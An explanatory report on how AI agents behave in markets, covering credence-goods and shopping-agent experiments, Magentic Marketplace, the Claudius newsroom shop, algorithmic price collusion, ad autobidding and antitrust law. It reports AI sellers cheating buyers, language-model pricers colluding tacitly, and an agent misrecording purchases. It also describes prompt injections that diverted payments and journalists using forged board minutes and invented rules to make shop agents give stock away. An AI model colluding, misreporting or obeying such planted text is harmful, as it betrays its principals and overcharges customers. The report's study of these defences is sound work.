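Inspection helps little when a buyer can't judge the product even after buying it. For example, a driver whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the new part. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for these services, with GPT-5.1 playing four sellers and four buyers.

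Each buyer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the sellers can tell which. One treatment costs the seller $6 and fixes either problem. Another costs $2 and fixes only a small one. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth $1.60. In the basic version, a seller can give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. A buyer who expects this should look only at the higher price, *p*. The cheap treatment works half the time, so the average gain is

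0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p,

which beats staying out only if *p* is below $3.40. Sellers with instructions to maximise their own earnings asked about $7. No buyers came, and the market collapsed.

When the same agents met for 16 rounds, the sellers cut their prices, and almost every buyer was taking part by the fourth round. But the higher price stayed around $4 to $6, and the sellers still chose the cheap treatment for nearly every big problem.

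The buyers seem to have judged offers by price alone. This is clearest in a one-round version where sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. Sellers with no stated goal asked about $4 for the cheap treatment, which earned them $2, and $7 for the expensive one, which earned them $1. A buyer could have worked out that these sellers would always prefer to give the cheap treatment. That made the offer worth $5 − $4 = $1 on average, less than staying out, but every buyer accepted.

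Rules that help people did not reliably help in markets with AI sellers. In an earlier experiment with human players, making sellers charge for the treatment they gave raised the market's efficiency from 13% to 34%. The same rule lowered efficiency from 47% to 9% when the sellers were GPT-5.1 agents with no stated goal. With these agents and no rule on charging, letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds raised the buyers' total income from $103 to $184. With self-interested sellers, it cut that income from $160 to $55, about half of what the buyers would have got by not taking part.

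Liability worked much better. When sellers had to solve the problem, every buyer took part, although some sellers still overcharged. Erlei and Meub tested liability only in single rounds. Telling the sellers to care about fairness also removed most of the cheating, but buyers don't control the sellers' instructions.

### Biases that need no lie

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop to measure what sways an AI buyer. The Columbia-led team showed three models eight products at a time, in two rows of four, and randomly varied their positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing product *j* is

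exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k),

where U_j adds up the effects of the product's features and the sum covers all eight products. Adding *b* to U_j multiplies the product's odds by e to the power *b*. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the shop's "Overall Pick" label added 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The label makes them 6.7 to 9, a chance of 42.6%.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
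|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of purchase with "Overall Pick" (10% without) | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Chance of purchase with "Sponsored" (10% without) | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Favoured columns | Middle two | First | Third and fourth |
| Average gain in market share from a rewritten description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

All three models were more likely to buy products in the top row. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 five times as likely to buy it. An instruction to ignore position barely reduced its effect.

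Another AI model was shown the competing products and their sales, then rewrote one product's description to improve it without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but the best one gained 23.6 percentage points. Some of these gains may be harmless, because a clearer description can help a buyer notice a real advantage.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured such influence as a price difference. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the model chose it half the time. With GPT-4o, a claim of more than 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% higher price, and a recommendation from experts offset a 19.8% higher price. The figures for Claude Sonnet were 1.8% and 1.6%, partly because it reacted more strongly to price.

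A popularity claim can be useful information, so giving it some weight isn't necessarily a mistake. But GPT-4o also accepted a price 22.3% higher for a listing that read "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for one that read "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both describe the same return rate.

Models are also prone to anchoring. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a camera generally sold for more when its seller opened at $550 than at $520. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first offer in a market shifted the opening offers of agents on the opposite side towards it, although the rules didn't require this.

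### Magentic Marketplace

The products in the Columbia team's shop couldn't answer questions. In Magentic Marketplace, the Microsoft simulation by Bansal and colleagues, agents act for both sides. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents deal with 300 businesses' agents, which sell restaurant meals or building work. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer's gain is

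value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. An agent that orders the wrong meal therefore loses the whole price.

Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses manipulative descriptions. These contained fake awards, false claims of popularity, warnings about food poisoning at rivals, or one of two prompt injections, the stronger of which posed as an emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically everything. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though the stronger injection diverted some of Gemini's restaurant payments. Prompt injection made GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send every payment to the manipulator. Fake awards and popularity claims also worked on the two small models.

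Models that resisted lies could still shop carelessly. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. In one set of tests, Sonnet 4.5 chose the first 93% of the time. This does no harm when the proposals are equally good, but when they differ, a business gains more by replying quickly than by improving its food.

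More choice also left customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, their total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might normally do better. Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred businesses and still did worse than with a short list.

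Bansal and colleagues suspect that extra conversations clutter the model's input, and that unsuitable businesses send offers early, when the agent is most likely to accept. If so, a seller could profit from flooding a market with mediocre listings, even if all of them are honest.

### The newsroom shop

The manipulative descriptions in Magentic Marketplace never changed, whereas people try another trick when one fails. In November 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude agent called Claudius run a snack shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks, ordering stock, setting prices and talking to customers on Slack.

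Joanna Stern's article about the experiment, republished by To Vima, says the agent, Claudius, was strict until nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One reporter spent more than 140 messages convincing Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and all the prices dropped to zero. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away, and its losses passed $1,000.

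Anthropic then replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Sonnet 4.5 and added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash. This worked until a reporter produced forged minutes in which the company's board suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. The two agents discussed the minutes, accepted them and made everything free again.

The newsroom model, Sonnet 4.5, was the one that did best against manipulation in Magentic Marketplace, but the two tests differed. In the newsroom, it had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic's customers use, and Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long message history might have made it lose track of its goals. The journalists also had days to find out what worked, which is impossible with a fixed text. They were unusually tough testers and had nothing to lose if the shop went bankrupt, whereas a supplier who forged documents would risk losing a customer.

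### What the defences cost

A developer can keep data separate from instructions by putting an ordinary program between the counterpart and the model. The program copies the price, quantity and delivery date out of each message and discards the rest, so a hidden instruction never reaches the model. But it also discards anything else that doesn't fit those fields, such as a supplier's offer to deliver half the order early at a discount. Liang and Xu's agents reached nearly as many agreements without messages as with them, but more agreements would probably be lost in more complicated deals.

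This separation does little to protect against false facts or biases. Allouah and colleagues replaced their web page with a plain ranked list of product data, and the models still favoured certain positions. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns choice probabilities instead of text. When they gave it the products as structured data that still included a strong popularity claim, the price premium that the claim could offset rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

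A developer could keep the negotiating model from leaking the buyer's $100 limit for the desk by giving the limit instead to a separate program that only approves or rejects offers. But if that program approves anything up to $100, a seller who starts at $120 and comes down $5 at a time will sell for exactly $100, so the negotiating model also needs a target of its own.

Suppose a principal is willing to pay up to $100 but tells its buying agent that the limit is $90, and sellers' minimum prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from $60 to $100. A quarter of the possible deals then fail. Those deals have an average surplus of $5, compared with $20 across all deals, so about 6% of the total surplus is lost. The principal gains overall if lower prices on the remaining deals save it more than that.

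Comparing several offers is the obvious remedy for a bias towards the first. An agent could be required to collect three quotes before paying, with a program ranking them by price and fit. Keeping the list short also avoids the trouble that Bansal and colleagues found with 100 search results. But a good offer may disappear while the agent compares. If accepting now would gain the buyer $18 and there is a 10% chance of losing the desk while waiting, waiting is worthwhile only if the comparison raises the gain to more than $20. This risk is negligible for a mass-produced kettle.

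Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that compulsory checks helped Claudius, an AI agent that ran shops at the company's offices. Claudius had to research a new product's price and delivery time before giving a quote. Its quotes became more realistic, which usually meant higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic ranks this requirement among its most effective changes but gives no figure for lost sales.

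Adding Seymour Cash as a supervisor was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. Ordinary software that blocked every sale below cost would have been harder to manipulate, whatever documents a customer produced, but it would also have blocked sensible discounts on sandwiches about to expire.

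### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models seem better at recognising crude attacks. In Magentic Marketplace, GPT-4.1 mostly ignored prompt injections that the older GPT-4o was completely vulnerable to. But GPT-OSS-20B, which is newer than GPT-4.1, did much worse, so age isn't the only factor. Basic shopping mistakes have also become rarer. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it more than a quarter of the time, while GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time in a similar test.

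Biases don't fade as steadily in newer models. Allouah and colleagues report that an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row of the shop to the top. A seller who had adapted to the old version would have had to adapt again, but the new version was no less exploitable. GPT-5.1 is newer than any model in Magentic Marketplace, but buyers using it ignored the sellers' incentives in the credence-goods market.

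*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later, more encouraging newsroom test, in which about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. The agent rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that told it to treat a request as official, but it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. The test was smaller than The Wall Street Journal's, and Lichtenberg doesn't name the model, so we can't tell from the two results how much resistance to manipulation has improved.

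A fairer test would give an old and a new model the same shop and pay the same group of people for every free snack they got. Those people should be allowed to use AI, because better models also help attackers. The Fortune editor wrote the forged letter with Claude, and Stern thought the board papers that brought down Seymour Cash were obviously AI-generated.

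## How algorithms set prices and bids against each other

Two pricing programs can end up overcharging customers together, even though they usually receive only numbers and not the kind of messages that sellers use to manipulate buying agents. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level by adapting to each other without an agreement, and explicit collusion when they agree to do so. Customers overpay in both cases, but competition law mainly forbids agreements.

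### When restraint pays

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, and someone who owned both could make a profit of $100 a day from it. If both shops charge the price that owner would set and split the customers, each makes $50 a day. If one shop undercuts the other by a few cents, it gets all the customers and makes nearly $100 that day. The next day its rival drops its price to cost, and neither shop makes a profit from then on.

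If δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow, restraint is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ).

Restraint is worth at least the $100 from undercutting only if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Restraint is worth $500 when δ is 0.9, but only $83 when δ is 0.4, so undercutting is then more profitable.

High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. With *n* equal shops, each gets 100/*n*, and the discount factor δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three shops and 3/4 for four. Slow reactions also make high prices harder to sustain. If there are two shops and the rival takes *k* days to respond, the condition becomes δ to the power *k* ≥ 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a shop that undercuts for seven days before its rival responds earns $522, more than the $500 from keeping prices high, but it earns only $469 if the rival responds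 after six days. Software that checks prices every few minutes therefore makes high prices easier to sustain.

This shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. Charging cost price every day is also an equilibrium. Sellers who can't talk have to arrive at the same high price, and each must expect the others to punish a price cut. People often fail at this. Early laboratory experiments found tacit collusion frequently with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more, though some groups of three or four in later experiments colluded more successfully.

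### How a program learns to price

Q-learning, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier, needs no knowledge of economics. The program keeps a table in which each row is a situation, such as "I charged $1.80 last time and my rival charged $1.70", and each column is a price it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. The program repeats four steps:

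1. It finds the row for the current situation, *s*.
2. It charges a price, *a*. This is usually the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes a random one, to gather information.
3. It records its profit, *r*, and the new situation, *s′*, which includes the rival's price.
4. It updates the cell it has just used:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + δ max Q(s′,a′)].

The part in square brackets is the new evidence, made up of the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how much the new evidence counts against the old estimate. Say the old estimate is $500, the profit is $30 and the best estimate in the new situation is $540. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is

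0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (30 + 0.95 × 540) = $506.45.

The formula has no term for the rival, but the rival's behaviour affects both *r* and *s′*. If the rival answers every price cut with a cut of its own, undercutting keeps leading to situations with low estimates, and the estimate for undercutting falls. The program can thus learn to avoid price cuts without any instructions about price wars.

### Learning to collude

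Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two such programs compete in a simulated market. Their products cost $1 each to make and differ slightly, so a cheaper seller doesn't win every customer. Seller *i*'s share of the potential customers is

exp((2 − p_i)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p_1)/0.25) + exp((2 − p_2)/0.25) + 1],

where the 1 represents people who buy nothing. With 100 potential customers, sellers who meet only once would both charge about $1.47 in equilibrium and earn $22.29 each. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 on each.

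The programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the previous period, which gave them 225 situations and a table of 3,375 cells. They played until neither had changed its preferred prices for 100,000 periods. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learners will settle like this, but nearly all of them did. The researchers then measured the profit gain,

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

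It ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the learning settings. In the version studied most closely, it was 85%, or about $32 a period for each seller.

High profits don't prove collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one of the trained programs to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging $1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly $1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

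Under the demand formula, the most profitable price cut from $1.78 raises the cheater's profit from about $32.30 to $35.50 for one period. In the next period, the punishment brings both prices to near $1.54, and the cheater earns about $25. That loss exceeds the initial gain, even before counting later periods. On average, cheating reduced a program's discounted profits by 3% to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

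The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion made no sense. Without memory they couldn't punish anyone, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and most of that could come from the coarse list of prices. The general condition for restraint is

δ ≥ (D − M) / (D − N),

where D is the one-period profit from undercutting, M the profit from restraint and N the competitive profit. In the kettle example this gives 1/2. In the simulated market, the best cut from the monopoly price earns about $41.20, so the threshold is (41.20 − 33.75)/(41.20 − 22.29), or about 0.39.

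Collusion weakened when the researchers complicated the market, but it didn't disappear.

| Version of the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Large random swings in demand | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |

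### Is the learning too slow to matter?

With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is about 590 days at one price a minute, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day, which is too long for a shop to let its software try out random prices.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original 850,000 learning periods. Training in advance therefore helps, but 85,000 periods is still a long time for most shops.

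### Language models as pricers

A language model can start setting prices without any of this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in essentially the same market. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, a model read both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was software, and the two models could communicate only through their prices.

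The researchers wrote two prompts that told the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The profit prompt then repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The undercutting prompt suggested trying risky or aggressive options and stated that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times, with both sellers using it.

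Prices ended up above the competitive level with both prompts. With the undercutting prompt, prices averaged $1.69 and profits averaged $28.62, a profit gain of 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly level, and profits came close to the monopoly maximum. The extra hint about demand was unnecessary, since models with each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price typically sells more.

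The models' notes offer a partial explanation. Under the profit prompt, the models wrote more about maintaining prices and avoiding price wars, and less about undercutting. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and swapped in different notes. Warnings about price wars raised the next price by about 4 cents, and advice to undercut lowered it by about the same amount. These effects are modest, given that the competitive and monopoly prices are 45 cents apart. Explicit mentions of price wars were also rare, at 239 out of 88,419 sentences.

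The language models retaliated against price cuts much less than the Q-learners did. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller predicted a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next period. With the undercutting prompt, it predicted a cut of about 0.2 cents. Such mild retaliation might not make undercutting unprofitable, so the models may have missed easy profits.

A mixed experiment supports the same conclusion. When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting seller charged less than its rival and earned more. To choose between the prompts, a company would also need to know what it would have earned using the same prompt as its rival. If undercutting earns more in that comparison too, companies that test their prompts could gradually move towards lower prices.

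Telling the models that earlier profits are better than later ones barely lowered prices. In theory, this instruction should encourage price cuts, but when Fish and colleagues added it to the undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.685, against $1.689 without it. References to price wars also appeared more often in the models' notes.

In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19, a profit gain of 43%. This gain was lower than GPT-4's with the undercutting prompt, so the newer model wasn't more successful at colluding. But the median profit was $29.19, so a few poor runs seem to have pulled down the average. Related work by the same group found that Claude and Gemini models also set high prices, to varying degrees. In a simulated shop, models that could email each other formed cartels.

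### Unlike rivals and complicated markets

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most of these studies pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other. Real companies use different models and private prompts, update them at different times and have different information.

In the kettle example, a shop with discount factor δ will avoid undercutting the other only if its share of the monopoly profit is at least 1 − δ. A patient shop with a factor of 0.9 needs 10%, while an impatient one with a factor of 0.4 needs 60%. An even split would fail, but giving the impatient shop 60% and the patient one 40% would satisfy both. The shops would have to find a price and an uneven split of the customers without talking.

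The experiments partly answer this objection. Q-learners still colluded when their costs differed widely, and language models still colluded when their prompts differed. But neither result covers two companies with different models, data and expectations about the future.

Real markets are also more complicated. A seller may cut its price because its supplier gave it a discount, and a rival that sees only the lower price can't tell this from cheating. Calvano and colleagues didn't test private cost changes like this, and they tested other complications one at a time, whereas a shop with thousands of products, seasonal demand and new competitors faces all of them together.

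Complicated markets can also offer other ways to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on experiments from 2024 in which companies run by language models sold several products and divided the market by specialising in different goods. It also cites work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learn strategies that together exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. This harms customers without any seller needing to coordinate with another.

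Companies are adopting pricing software. In 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a finding that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010.

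### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from petrol stations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Germany makes stations' prices public, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets a program monitor every nearby rival.

The researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They checked how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in the summer of 2017. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as the maker of software that German stations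 widely adopted.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because stations may buy software when they already expect their margins to change. The team used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether each of its stations would adopt. Head offices often help pay for new technology, so part of the decision should be unrelated to conditions at any one station.

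Clark and Ershov (2023) put the average increase in margins at roughly 15% in their research summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Assad and colleagues found an increase only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing, and Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%. If a station earned 8 cents per litre, a 40% increase would add 3.2 cents per litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank.

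This pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations understand their customers better, because that could also help a station with no competitors or one whose neighbour hadn't adopted the software. Where every station had adopted it, stations also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This response to price cuts is at least similar to the punishment in the simulations.

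The study has two main weaknesses. Some of the stations it counted as adopters may not have used the software. And if a brand changed something else at the same time, such as its pricing policy, the study could have mistaken the effect of that change for an effect of the software. Clark and Ershov also point out that nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, higher margins might come from a shared supplier rather than from separate programs learning about each other. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software company broke competition law, and they suggest that the authorities take a census of the software.

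### Automated bidding for advertisements

Bidders in an auction gain by keeping prices down, unlike sellers, who collude to keep them up. Software probably bids against software most often in online advertising, where a search for "flowers" can start an auction among florists before the results appear.

Few florists choose each bid themselves. An advertiser usually sets a daily budget and a goal, such as clicks or sales, and may add a target like an average cost of $10 per sale. Bidding software, often run by the advertising platform itself, does the rest. In simplified form, it bids

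m × (chance that a click leads to a sale) × (value of a sale),

where *m* is a multiplier that controls spending. If 5% of clicks lead to a sale worth $20, a click is worth $1, and a multiplier of 0.6 gives a bid of 60 cents. Suppose the software planned to spend $5 in an hour but spent $6. It might then cut the multiplier by 10%, to 0.54, and bid 54 cents for a similar click. The other florists' software makes the same kind of adjustment. When one florist raises its budget, its rivals' clicks become more expensive, their money runs out faster and their multipliers fall.

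#### Bid cycles

Early search advertisers changed their bids by hand or with simple scripts, and the results were less stable. On Overture, a search advertising pioneer that Yahoo later bought, the highest bidder got the top position, and each advertiser paid its own bid for every click.

For example, two florists might bid for two ad positions with a minimum bid of 10 cents per click. The top position brings 100 clicks a day and the lower one 60. The first florist values a click at 80 cents and the second at $1. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the price reaches about 38 cents. The first florist would then earn 100 × $0.42 = $42 a day at the top, the same as the 60 × $0.70 = $42 it could earn in the lower position with the minimum bid. It therefore drops to 10 cents, its rival drops to 11 cents to save money, and the climb starts again, which produces a sawtooth pattern when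 the bids are graphed over time.

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, found this kind of behaviour in Overture's records from June 2002 to June 2003. They estimated that Overture could have earned more by preventing it. The florists in the example don't need to collude to behave this way, because each is making its best response at every step.

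In 2002, Google introduced a version of the ad auction in which advertisers pay only enough to beat the next bid below theirs. Advertisers no longer gained by constantly lowering their bids to one cent above a rival's, but Edelman and Ostrovsky found that strategic bidding continued on both companies' systems.

#### What the bidder is trying to achieve

In a second-price auction for a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can maximise its profit by bidding what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do.

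That advice fails if the software has a different goal. Suppose a sale is worth $10 to a florist, and the software can get one sale for $4 and another for $14. To maximise profit, it should buy only the $4 sale and earn $6. But if its instructions are to get as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $10, it should buy both. They cost $18 together, an average of $9, and the florist's profit falls to $2. The $14 price also means that another advertiser was willing to pay that much, so the ad has gone to the business that valued it less, and the platform has collected more money.

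Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta (2019) proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* that when all advertisers use optimal automated bidders of this general kind, the total value they receive in equilibrium is at least half of what a central planner could achieve. This is a worst-case bound, so actual losses may be much smaller.

An advertiser may also gain by giving its own bidding software false information. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan analysed bidding agents that learn by tracking regret, as the poker programs did. They found that users could profit by giving their agents a false value for the item in second-price auctions, but did best to give the true value in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. This is the opposite of the usual advice for people who bid for themselves.

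#### Bidders that hold back

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that Q-learning bidders kept their bids well below the item's value in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. Telling bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won made the auctions more competitive. Google gave bidders this information when it moved to first-price auctions for ads on other companies' websites.

Fish and colleagues ran a similar auction with GPT-4 and gave their agents the information. Two bidders competed repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so in equilibrium each should bid the full value and earn nothing. When the prompt mentioned the benefits of low bids, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per round, which would leave the seller with about $77 for a $100 item. When it mentioned the benefits of high bids, each bidder earned only 0.6%, and the seller would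 get nearly $99. The seller therefore earned over a fifth less with the first prompt, although the two prompts differed by only one sentence. The test covered just 12 runs per prompt and used an old model.

### Why competition law misses tacit collusion

The main American law against cartels, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Its European counterpart, Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty, covers agreements and "concerted practices". Two shop owners who separately install pricing programs that learn, and who never communicate, have not made an agreement. Clark and Ershov conclude that their conduct would be legal in most countries even if prices rose.

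The rule made sense for human sellers. High prices don't prove collusion, since they can also result from high costs or strong demand, and a manager's plan to punish price cuts may exist only in the manager's head. A court would also struggle to write an order against tacit collusion, because it can hardly tell a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

American cases have therefore concentrated on software that rivals share. Their legal theory is a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors never meet but coordinate through a common partner. The most prominent cases are against RealPage, a Texas company that recommends rents to landlords. Nine states and the US Department of Justice alleged that it collected confidential data from competing landlords, including rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies, and used it to recommend prices. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney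 General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the company also used several methods to get landlords to accept its recommendations automatically.

Tenants began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements compensate tenants but don't establish that the pricing was illegal.

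RealPage has also settled with the Justice Department. Under terms announced in November 2025, its software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and may train on such data only once it is at least a year old. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage argued the deal left the states with nothing to sue over, and that the states disagreed. Around the start of October 2026, the court refused to dismiss their case. The landlord LivCor has separately agreed to pay $7 million and stop using other landlords' non-public data to set rents. The District of Columbia has its own lawsuit, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027.

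Competitors don't violate antitrust law just by using the same pricing software. Guests sued several Las Vegas hotel operators in 2023 for using the same pricing program, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for the hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. Each hotel had chosen to license the program and could reject its recommendations, and the program didn't pass one hotel's confidential data to another.

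#### State laws

California responded with AB 325, a law that took effect in January 2026. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, as well as coercing another business into adopting its recommendations. It also makes it easier to bring a case under California's main competition law. A plaintiff must describe a plausible conspiracy but no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

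New York passed a stricter law in October 2025, though it covers only rental housing. It restricts software that gathers information from several landlords and recommends rents, even when the information is public.

Neither law covers most of the behaviour in the experiments. Suppose two kettle shops use the same language model, and each model reads the other shop's public prices. California might well count the model as a common pricing algorithm, but the shops have neither conspired nor coerced anyone. If they use different models, even that definition may not apply. The German petrol stations would raise the same difficulty if each had bought its software independently.

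#### Testing the software

Investigators can run pricing software to see how it behaves, which they cannot do with a person. Calvano and colleagues suggest that courts and agencies obtain a suspected pricing program and test it in a simulation of its market. Clark and Ershov discuss banning particular pricing rules, such as one that answers every price cut with immediate retaliation. Such a ban could miss some cases, because *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) shows that prices can approach the monopoly level even when neither seller's program contains a threat.

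Language models would be harder to test than the older programs. Their pricing rule isn't written down, and a sentence in the prompt can change it. Asking the model doesn't help much either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, the response was no. An investigator would need the exact model version, the prompt and the stored notes. The investigator would also have to run them against the rivals' software, since a program that looks harmless against one opponent may keep prices high against another.

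## How trading agents affect each other in financial markets

Traders in a financial market have less control over prices than a shop's pricing program does, because the market price depends on everyone's orders and each new order changes what the other traders see. A trading program that reacts to prices is therefore reacting partly to other programs, and sometimes to the effects of its own earlier trades.

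### The order book

An exchange keeps the unfilled orders for each share in an order book. A limit order states the worst price its sender will accept and waits in the book until someone takes it. A market order trades immediately against the best orders already waiting. Here is an invented book for one share:

| Shares wanted | Price | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 500 |
| | $10.02 | 300 |
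| | $10.01 | 100 |
| 200 | $10.00 | |
| 400 | $9.99 | |

The spread is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, here one cent. Suppose an agent sends a market order to buy 600 shares. It gets 100 at $10.01, 300 at $10.02 and 200 at $10.03, an average of just under $10.022. The cheapest shares left cost $10.03, so the spread has tripled, and anyone watching the book can see it.

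The other traders then respond. A market maker, which earns the spread by constantly offering both to buy and to sell, may suspect that the buyer knows something it doesn't and raise its own prices. A trend follower may buy because the price has risen. A pension fund halfway through a large purchase of the same share has to pay more for the rest. Even an order that never trades can have these effects, because a large bid at $10.00 looks like demand. Some traders place such bids intending to cancel them before they trade, a practice called spoofing that is illegal in the United States.

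A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. The made-up order book is not very liquid, since $6,000 was enough to move the price.

### Three kinds of trader

| | How it decides | Typical speed | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based system** | Rules that people wrote | Microseconds to minutes | Routine, and a large part of trading in major share markets |
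| **Learning system** | A model fitted to past data, or trial and error | Milliseconds to days | Routine for forecasts and for splitting up large orders |
| **Language-model agent** | Reads text and reasons in words | Seconds to minutes | Research tasks at trading firms; live trading mostly on crypto platforms |

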